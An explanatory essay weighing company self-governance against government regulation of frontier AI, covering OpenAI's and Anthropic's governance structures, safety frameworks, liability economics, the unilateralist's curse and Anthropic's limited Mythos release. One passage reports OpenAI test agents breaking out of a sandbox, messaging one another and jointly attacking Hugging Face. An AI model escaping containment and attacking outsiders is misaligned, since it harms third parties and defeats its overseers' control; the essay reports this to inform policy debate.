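# Company self-governance or government regulation of frontier AI

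## Who decides what frontier AI companies build and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies can afford to train one. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Their chief executives largely decide what the companies train, what they release and when they stop.

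The debate over company self-governance and government regulation is about whether frontier AI companies should continue to decide for themselves what they build and release. Critics argue that no executive should make these decisions alone when the worst outcomes would fall on people outside the company. Their opponents answer that officials can be slow or badly informed, can come to serve the industry they supervise, and can misuse the same power. Company leaders argue on both sides, and all of them stand to gain or lose money depending on the answer. This is a reason to check their arguments, but not to dismiss them.

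### The decisions at stake

Six of an AI company's decisions matter most to outsiders. The company decides whether to start a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a model. It decides whether to begin internal deployment, in which its own staff use the model in their work, often before any customer can. It then chooses whether to release the model or withhold it from some or all customers. It can also decide to pause any of this work. After an accident, it decides what to disclose and how soon, within any limits set by reporting laws.

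OpenAI faced most of these choices in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that models under test had broken out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes the sequence of events. Roughly 1,200 agents, copies of the models working on tasks on their own, had found a way to message one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched the server and resumed cyber testing three days later. OpenAI then took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and by that time Hugging Face had already disclosed it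 publicly.

All the choices that led to the attack came before any release, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have covered them. It is also unclear whether the chief executive made them. Employees handling an incident judged that the test could continue, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone raised the question with the directors responsible for safety.

### From safety test to release

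A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version was still in force in September 2026. It covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyber attack, and AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model reaches the High threshold if it would make known routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones.

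Staff first test a new model for those capabilities. The framework also provides for outside parties to evaluate the model and try to break its safeguards. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group makes a recommendation to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who then decides. The Safety and Security Committee ranks above him. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

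That committee has strong formal powers. OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object to its 2025 restructuring, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms. The committee can demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where the framework's thresholds would allow the release. It also has an "effective approval right" over company actions that bear on safety and security. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models.

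OpenAI's framework contained no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because the company had planned to write them before any model got there. Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, approached that level in cyber capability before the safeguards were written. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and according to Not For Private Gain, it still had not updated the framework when it designated Astra as Critical. The group calls the measures OpenAI did take, such as restricted network access and extra monitoring, improvised. A more favorable reading is that OpenAI stopped, added protections and then continued, which is roughly what a framework is meant to make a company do. On either reading, OpenAI was deciding what counted as safe enough while it prepared to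 release the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it breaks this one. The framework mainly covers models used by people outside the company, and it makes outside input optional, so OpenAI is legally bound to fewer promises than it makes in the Preparedness Framework.

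### What directors owe, and to whom

In any corporation, the chief executive answers to a board of directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors have a duty of care (they must inform themselves before they decide) and a duty of loyalty (they must put the corporation's interests ahead of their own). They owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, not to strangers whom a product might harm. Directors may spend money on safety, and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, but they must justify the spending as good for the company and its owners in the long run.

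OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a variant of the ordinary form. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the company names in its charter. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale to that effect. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, and the company warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for that reason, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

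Public benefit corporation status gives directors discretion to balance the interests of shareholders and the public, but little instruction on how to do so. A board that delays a model on safety grounds has a defence if shareholders sue, but a board that releases on schedule can claim just as plausibly to have balanced those interests. Delaware lets only shareholders above a minimum holding sue over this balancing, so the members of the public whose interests directors must consider cannot enforce it.

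OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety and security issues. Under the California memorandum, they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. A release date, for example, can be described as a safety question or a commercial one, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation.

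Frontier AI companies face financial pressure over what they build and release, whatever their charters say. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June. Altman later said that OpenAI would not list until it could make confident safety claims, because public investors might push it to put their expectations first. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals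 Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports both this remark and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, whose expectations would presumably also put pressure on the company.

### Who controls the five companies

In law the board appoints and removes a chief executive, so control comes down to who picks the board.

| Developer | Legal form | Who can remove the chief executive | Who holds voting control |
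|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit; unlisted as of autumn 2026 | The company's board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can replace | The OpenAI Foundation, for the choice of directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed November 2026 | The board; a trust elects four of its seven members | The seven co-founders jointly, with 50.1% of votes on most matters |
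| Google DeepMind | Unit of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Alphabet's management, which answers to Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, through shares with extra votes (as of 2025) |
| Meta | Listed corporation | The board, whose members Mark Zuckerberg's votes can replace | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes (as of 2025) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed June 2026 | SpaceX's board | Elon Musk |

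According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, even though it held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft held slightly more, at roughly 27%. The California memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so Not For Private Gain calls the removal power non-exclusive.

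The arrangement looks weakest at the Foundation's own board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were virtually identical. Altman sat on both, and at the outset Kolter was the only director who sat only on the Foundation's board. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required a second such director within a year. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who joins the safety committee and is only an observer on the company's board. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce, and he recuses himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Even with him on the Foundation's board, most of the directors who would have to replace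 the company's board also sit on it.

At Anthropic, two bodies each hold one special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. It can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the directors it chooses. A company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors, and each founder has one vote on how to use them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that if most founders cannot agree, the votes attached to their share follow the split among public shareholders. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days.

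The trust's majority may not hold firmly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A smaller concern comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the charter before the listing. One of the trust's four seats was then vacant, which left six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

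Google DeepMind has no public shareholders. Google and Facebook (now Alphabet and Meta) both listed with a class of stock that gave their founders extra votes, and SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Such arrangements are not unique to AI companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. No coalition of other shareholders can outvote Zuckerberg, but Amodei's six co-founders can outvote him, and this difference matters for the argument about lone executives.

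### What the dispute is about

One of two economic ideas behind the case for outside authority is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A household with a wood stove gets the warmth, but its neighbours breathe some of the smoke. Similarly, a frontier developer that releases an unsafe model keeps the revenue but shares the damage with everyone else.

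A public good is something that nobody can be stopped from using, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A street lamp lights the pavement even for residents who paid nothing towards it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Safety from a catastrophe is also a public good. A company that slows down bears the whole burden but gets only a small part of the benefit, and its rivals may overtake it. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

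Sceptics of regulation use the term "regulatory capture" for the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. For example, taxi owners who fill the seats on a town's taxi licensing board could turn down new applicants in the name of quality control.

The dispute is over who has the final say on which decisions. Hardly anyone defends an executive whom nobody can check or wants the state to build every frontier model. Under internal governance, the checks that a company places on itself, the company could keep the final say on all six decisions. Under external oversight, a body that the company does not control and cannot dismiss could take over one or several of them. For example, a legislature might create a release veto, a legal power to block or reverse the release of a model, and still let the company decide whether to start training.

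Under California's memorandum with OpenAI, the Attorney General gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or a change of control, and advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's powers. The memorandum gives the state no vote on whether OpenAI releases a particular model.

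## The argument that no chief executive should decide alone

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and they left after he returned a few days later. Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, published in The Economist the following May, that they had joined hoping OpenAI's nonprofit-controlled structure would become a model for others. They reasoned that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, and the attempt didn't work. They concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should start to regulate immediately.

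The two had seen a frontier developer from the inside, which few critics have. They had also lost a boardroom fight, and directors who joined after it disputed their account, although Business Insider reported that they stood by the decision to remove Altman. Even if they are right about what happened, one structure failed once, which is thin evidence about every structure a company might adopt. But the argument does not have to rest on their experience. It can run as follows:

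1. Some decisions about frontier models carry a small chance of catastrophic harm to people outside the company.
2. The company profits from a release but cannot lose more than it is worth, so it will accept more risk than is good for everyone.
3. Several companies can each release a dangerous model on their own judgement, so a mistake by any one of them is enough to cause the harm.
4. The people exposed to the harm did not choose the person who decides and cannot remove that person.
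5. A catastrophic decision with even one of these defects needs a check by someone who does not share the defect.
6. Therefore no chief executive should have the final say on such decisions alone.

The conflict of interest, the risk of error and the lack of consent are each enough reason not to let a chief executive decide alone. All three also apply to a board of directors, which usually answers to the same shareholders and relies on the same staff for information, and which the public did not elect. OpenAI's safety committee avoids the conflict of interest on paper, because it must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, but it is still one company's committee. Anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why a company's own directors would be a sufficient check, or look for one outside the company.

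### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a new model. The figures here are invented. The release would earn the company $10 billion and would be worth $40 billion to society, including the company's share. If it led to a catastrophe, society would lose $10 trillion, but the company would lose at most its entire value, $500 billion.

A company that cares only about money will release the model if its gain is larger than its expected loss, which is the loss multiplied by its probability. The company's gain and expected loss are equal at a risk of 2%, since 2% of $500 billion is $10 billion. Society's are equal at a risk of 0.4%, since 0.4% of $10 trillion is $40 billion. At any risk between 0.4% and 2%, releasing the model benefits the company on average but makes society worse off on average.

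| Chance of catastrophe | Company's average result | Society's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +$9 billion | +$20 billion |
| 1% | +$5 billion | −$60 billion |
| 3% | −$5 billion | −$260 billion |

The gap comes from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose only what they have invested. Once damages have used up the company's $500 billion, victims cannot claim the rest from the shareholders' own savings. A catastrophe that causes $10 trillion in damage therefore costs the owners no more than one that causes $500 billion.

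Making the owners pay for all the harm would make the company too cautious. With $10 trillion at stake and only $10 billion to gain, it would refuse any release with a risk above 0.1%. Three quarters of the benefits go to other people, so the company would hold back a model with a 0.2% risk even though society would gain $20 billion on average from its release.

The argument also fails for smaller accidents. If the worst outcome cost $500 billion and the company had to pay all of it, the company would still release only if the risk were below 2%, but society would gain from the release at any risk below 8%. With these figures, the company takes too much risk only if a catastrophe would cost more than $2 trillion, four times what the company is worth. The gap also narrows as companies grow. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion when its shares began trading, and a company worth that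 much would release only if the risk were below 0.5%, assuming the release still earned it only $10 billion.

No executive can decide this way, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe to within a percentage point. The people who decide may also care about more than money, and they would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. So the example shows the direction of the pressure but gives little idea of its strength.

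People inside the companies describe that pressure. Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. In those remarks, neither man named a release that the company got wrong as a result. Their testimony makes the second premise more believable, but it doesn't show how often commercial pressure determines the outcome.

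### One mistake among five companies

Companies with no conflict of interest could still cause a disaster. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that people who all want the best for everyone will do too many harmful things if each can act alone. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people there could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

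In the paper's model, each member of a group estimates how good or bad an action would be for society. The estimate is the true value plus a random error, and each member acts if their own estimate is positive. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each of N members has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one. The probability that at least one of them acts is then:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Here 1 − p is the chance that one member judges correctly, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N members do.

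Suppose five companies each have a model that would be harmful to release, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%.

Adding more equally careful companies makes this worse. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the most optimistic company goes ahead whatever the average is, and the larger the group, the more its most optimistic member is likely to overestimate. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize.

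The 41% figure holds only if the companies make their mistakes independently. They probably share some blind spots, because they run similar tests and hire from the same pool of researchers. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a harmful release would be 10%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%.

Shared blind spots lower the 41% chance of a harmful release, but they also make outside checks less useful. If an evaluator with a 10% error rate must also approve each release, and its mistakes are independent of the companies', the chance falls from 41% to about 4%. It stays at 41% if the evaluator relies on each company's own tests and repeats its verdict.

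A check must also bind every company. If four of the five submitted to a perfect reviewer, the fifth would still have a 10% chance of releasing the harmful model. If only one submitted, there would be a 34% chance that at least one of the other four would release it. An American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but it could not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model in China. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone deferred to their own country's laws, the country with the most favourable view of the action would be the most likely to allow it.

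A mistake matters more when nobody can undo it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model after the company publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that published a model's weights in January 2025.

The same formula applies to vetoes. If five separate bodies could each block a beneficial release, and each had a 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. If legislators gave many agencies a veto to guard against one careless company, they would make harmful releases less likely but increase the risk of blocking beneficial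 ones.

One solution in the paper requires no authority, because each member of the group could hold back unless the action looked clearly beneficial. In a version of the model with four members, each should act only if the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in the estimates. This works well only if every company does it, and a company that is confident in its own judgement has little reason to hold back.

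Another solution to the curse is in tension with the conclusion that no chief executive should decide alone. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group would do much better if it let its tallest member decide, because the most optimistic member would no longer get their way every time. They don't recommend this, since the tallest member's judgement may be poor and few people would accept the rule. But by the same logic, a single chief executive with authority over all five companies would also avoid the curse. The curse is therefore a reason not to let five executives decide separately, but the argument needs its premise about consent to rule out one of them deciding for everybody.

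### The consent of the people at risk

A person who has never used ChatGPT could still be the victim of a cyber attack carried out with it. That person cannot vote for OpenAI's chief executive, and refusing to buy the product would not protect them. According to this argument, even a wise and unselfish executive has no right to impose a catastrophic risk on people who cannot hold him to account.

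Amodei told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies", Rogelberg reports. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, so companies were largely policing themselves.

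Amodei was arguing for regulation, and some people distrust his motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to an Anthropic warning about AI-powered hacking by accusing the people promoting it of seeking regulatory capture. But Amodei is right that nobody elected him, whatever his motives are.

OpenAI made a similar admission in June 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a set of proposals for federal law, states that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". Yet OpenAI wants developers to keep the final decision on each release, after a government evaluation. Releases set the pace of AI, so it is hard to see why the pace would need democratic consent but the releases would not.

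Accountability could come from somewhere other than a government. IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, an essay about OpenAI's board crisis, criticises the four directors who dismissed Altman for barely explaining their decision. It is equally doubtful about state regulation, which it calls sluggish, and favours corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests. Moving decisions from a chief executive to a board that the public also did not choose would not meet this demand.

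Polls give some idea of what Americans want, though the wording of the questions matters. In a February and March 2026 poll reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% of respondents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". When Gallup offered people a trade-off, about 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

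In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Most respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported. Distrust was already high in July 2023, when 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), although the think tank behind that survey favours a cautious approach to AI.

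People also doubt the government. Majorities in every age group did not expect its policies to ensure that people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in October 2026. When another pollster asked who should manage the technology, the most common answer was companies and government together, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

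These results are good evidence that Americans do not want companies to have sole control, but they give little support to any particular replacement. None of the questions is about a release veto, and someone who supports "safety standards" might mean anything from a published checklist to a licence. The polls also leave out people in other countries, who would face the same risks but cannot vote in American elections.

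### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic faced a decision of this kind. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it.

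On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay.

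Critics saw this as proof of the problem. Just Security argued that people had reason to feel relieved but were not protected, since no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the next company might see the same capabilities and release its model. Defenders saw this as restraint, and *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an essay by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, calls the project the most robust attempt so far at self-governance for frontier models. It also concedes that the project had no binding power to block a launch and that some people dismissed it as marketing.

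Both sides have a point, because Anthropic made two decisions. The first was to withhold the model, which meant giving up revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies always put profit first. But Anthropic gained publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest companies, so it sacrificed less than it seems. A single company's cautious decision is also weak evidence of what its competitors would do.

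Withholding the model could only delay the risk. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The problem with five separate decision-makers is that one company's restraint does not bind the rest. Anthropic's restraint was also imperfect. Just Security notes that, within weeks of the announcement, there were reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos.

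The second decision, who should get the model first, is harder to defend. Anthropic chose the participants itself, and an organisation with early access could repair its software while others waited. OpenAI responded by announcing its own security programme, which it said would avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use". The people who assess AI's risks in the public interest were left out, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic warned big companies about Mythos*, although the article acknowledges that another company might have just released the model.

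In April, US agencies were asking Anthropic for access to its Mythos model and the White House was negotiating the terms, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). But two weeks later the White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, said officials were worried about a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said talks were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

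On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It said each had to meet its security requirements, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. So officials had some influence over who got the model, but they used it in private negotiations, and the public learned of their objection from a newspaper.

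Ten days later the government used a more formal power and ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to disable both for all customers. Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said that this order lacked a fair and transparent process. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The order makes Just Security's claim in April that no government could have stopped Anthropic look too strong, at least for the United States.

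A release veto would not have changed who got Mythos Preview. A proposal in Just Security would let regulators pause a deployment, but only once a developer wants to make its model broadly available. Anthropic did not want a broad release, so it would still have chosen the first users on its own. A legislature that objected to that choice would need to give an outside body power over limited access, or at least set the criteria for granting it.

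Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best place for the work. By October, Anthropic still ran the programme but had moved towards a more open system, in which qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

### Risky decisions in other industries

One objection is that chief executives make risky decisions every day. If a carmaker's brakes or a chemical company's storage tanks fail, they could kill people who had no say in choosing the chief executive. Few people conclude from this that these executives should lose the power to run their companies.

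For some of the most dangerous products, though, chief executives already do not have the final say. An American drug company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and an aircraft manufacturer needs the Federal Aviation Administration to certify a new airliner. Makers of most other products can pay for the harm they might plausibly cause, directly or through insurance, so they have good reason to be careful. Banks are a closer comparison to AI companies, because a large bank's failure can cost the public far more than the bank is worth. Regulators put large banks through stress tests, which Just Security uses as a model for testing AI before release.

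The objection holds for most of what AI companies do. The potential loss from a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, or from a new model that is slightly better at writing code, is far below the $2 trillion at which the hypothetical company became reckless. Liability for damages can deal with these cases, and requiring regulatory approval for every product would delay useful ones for little gain in safety.

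The argument therefore applies to a small number of decisions, and only if the first premise is true of them. The flaws that Mythos Preview found are real, and the software's maintainers fixed the published examples after Anthropic reported them. But no frontier model has yet caused a loss on the scale of the example, and estimates of how likely that is depend heavily on judgement. A reader who thinks such a catastrophe is practically impossible can reject the argument at the first premise.

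### Checks that do not come from the state

A second objection is that although a chief executive needs a check, the state does not have to provide it. *On private governance* defends this view. It distinguishes private governance from letting the industry govern itself, and accepts that formal law still has a role.

Other industries offer precedents. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, every nuclear utility in the United States joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since a meltdown at one plant would have turned the public against all of them. Manufacturers could hardly avoid certification by Underwriters Laboratories, a private company, once building codes, insurers and retailers relied on its certificates. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* draws on these cases to argue that a credible body needs independent experts and enough members that nobody can benefit from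 staying out. Refusing to join must put a company at a disadvantage, and a regulator, insurer or court must back the body's judgements.

Private bodies like these could answer part of the argument. An insurer that had to pay for a catastrophe would charge a company more for taking bigger risks, although no insurer could cover a loss of $10 trillion. Independent experts would catch some of the companies' mistakes. But a company could refuse to take part. OpenAI was not a participant in Project Glasswing when Anthropic announced it, and a company would be reluctant to submit to a scheme run by a rival.

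The same essay proposes ways to pressure such a company without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against a business that publicly promises to follow a code and then breaks it, but it can't use that power against a company that never made the promise. Cloud providers could refuse to host uncertified models. This would hurt a developer that rents its computers, but would have little effect on Google, which owns its data centres.

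The public doesn't choose private certifiers or chief executives, so both raise the question of consent. In the American securities industry, federal oversight partly addresses this problem. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by the industry, supervises brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees the Authority.

The objection is right that the state does not have to run the tests or judge every release. But it does have to make unwilling companies take part, because nobody else can do that reliably. A legislature could require every frontier developer to get an independent certifier's approval before a high-risk release, and leave the technical judgement to the certifier.

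## The case for governance inside the company

The staff of a frontier developer are the first to see what a new model can do. They usually know more than officials about how it works, and they can change a safeguard within days. Defenders of internal governance conclude that the company should keep making the decisions, at least until someone knows which rules work. A careless company can be sued and can lose customers and employees, so defenders can hold this view without believing that chief executives are wise or unselfish.

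### Knowledge that outsiders lack

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for leaving decisions to the people on the spot. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he pointed out that much useful knowledge is scattered among many people. A shipper, for example, knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. A central planner cannot collect all these facts, because many are out of date before they reach him and others can't be expressed as statistics.

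The engineer who runs a safety test may know things that the reported result leaves out. Suppose a developer gives a new model 20 attempts to break into a practice network, and it succeeds three times. The company reports a success rate of 15%, which is below a legal limit of 20%. But the engineer knows that the network crashed during eight of the failed attempts, so the model succeeded in three of 12 valid attempts, or 25%, which is above the limit. She can repair the network and repeat the test the next morning, while an official who sees only the report has no reason to ask about crashes.

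A chief executive who reads the same report knows no more than the official does. Hayek's point therefore supports giving more power to the engineer, but not necessarily to her boss. Warning signs had appeared inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the test in time. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that virtually all recent cases of misbehaving AI agents came to light only after the fact.

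Hayek also relied on prices to coordinate what people know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce. No such price exists for the risk that a release imposes on strangers. The engineer may know exactly what the model can do, but she can't learn from the company's accounts how much weight to give the danger.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman distinguish the technical deficit of governments from the democratic deficit of companies. Officials have a technical deficit because developers hold most of the relevant knowledge and often keep it secret. Greater expertise helps with that problem but not with the democratic deficit, because how much risk to accept is a question of values that the public has not asked companies to answer.

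### Speed and experiment

Company rules are also easier to change than laws. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) welcomed them, arguing that such commitments can be written and refined much faster than laws. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* warns that a regulation prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

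Speed matters most when nobody knows which safeguards work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes AI as a classic case of the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control early, when people know least about the harm it will do, and much harder to control once they know more. In the meantime, different companies can try different safeguards. One might release a powerful model to a few trusted organisations and another might release it to everyone with filters, and both would learn something they could not have learned under a single national rule.

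This has two difficulties. Other companies can learn from a failed safeguard only if the developer publishes the failure, which it has little reason to do. And a company can loosen a rule as quickly as it can tighten one. The same speed let OpenAI resume its cyber testing within days of the server crash, before the attack on Hugging Face.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views voluntary standards favourably, but with reservations. In October 2026, Londoño (2026) wrote in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord AI companies had signed at the White House was a positive step in many ways but left questions unanswered. He was much less impressed by an unpublished White House framework for voluntary testing. Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* quotes his complaint that the framework overlooked the question of what the rules were meant to achieve.

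These are good reasons to keep detailed technical instructions out of law, but weaker reasons to have no law. Hadfield and Freedman point out that a government can specify a result, such as a maximum accident rate, and leave the method to the company. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a state could ban poisonous substances or require precautions in their use without replacing the market. In the invented test, a law could require the developer to measure break-in capability reliably and leave the engineer to decide how.

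### Lawsuits, customers, insurers and staff

Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026), a conservative commentary, argues that voluntary commitments do not need a regulator to enforce them, because a company that releases an unsafe model risks lawsuits, lost customers, public distrust and investor backlash.

Market pressure works best when the harm falls on the people who pay. If a model keeps deleting customers' files, they will switch to a competitor. But the victim of the July attack was Hugging Face, so a ChatGPT subscriber had little reason to cancel. Trout similarly finds that market forces do much to reinforce liability for faulty products and small risks, but provide too little discipline for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders.

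Those outsiders can sue. Developers already owe a duty of reasonable care, and Hadfield and Freedman report that plaintiffs are bringing claims over self-harm in which a chatbot played a part. But because of limited liability, lawsuits are least effective at deterring the largest losses.

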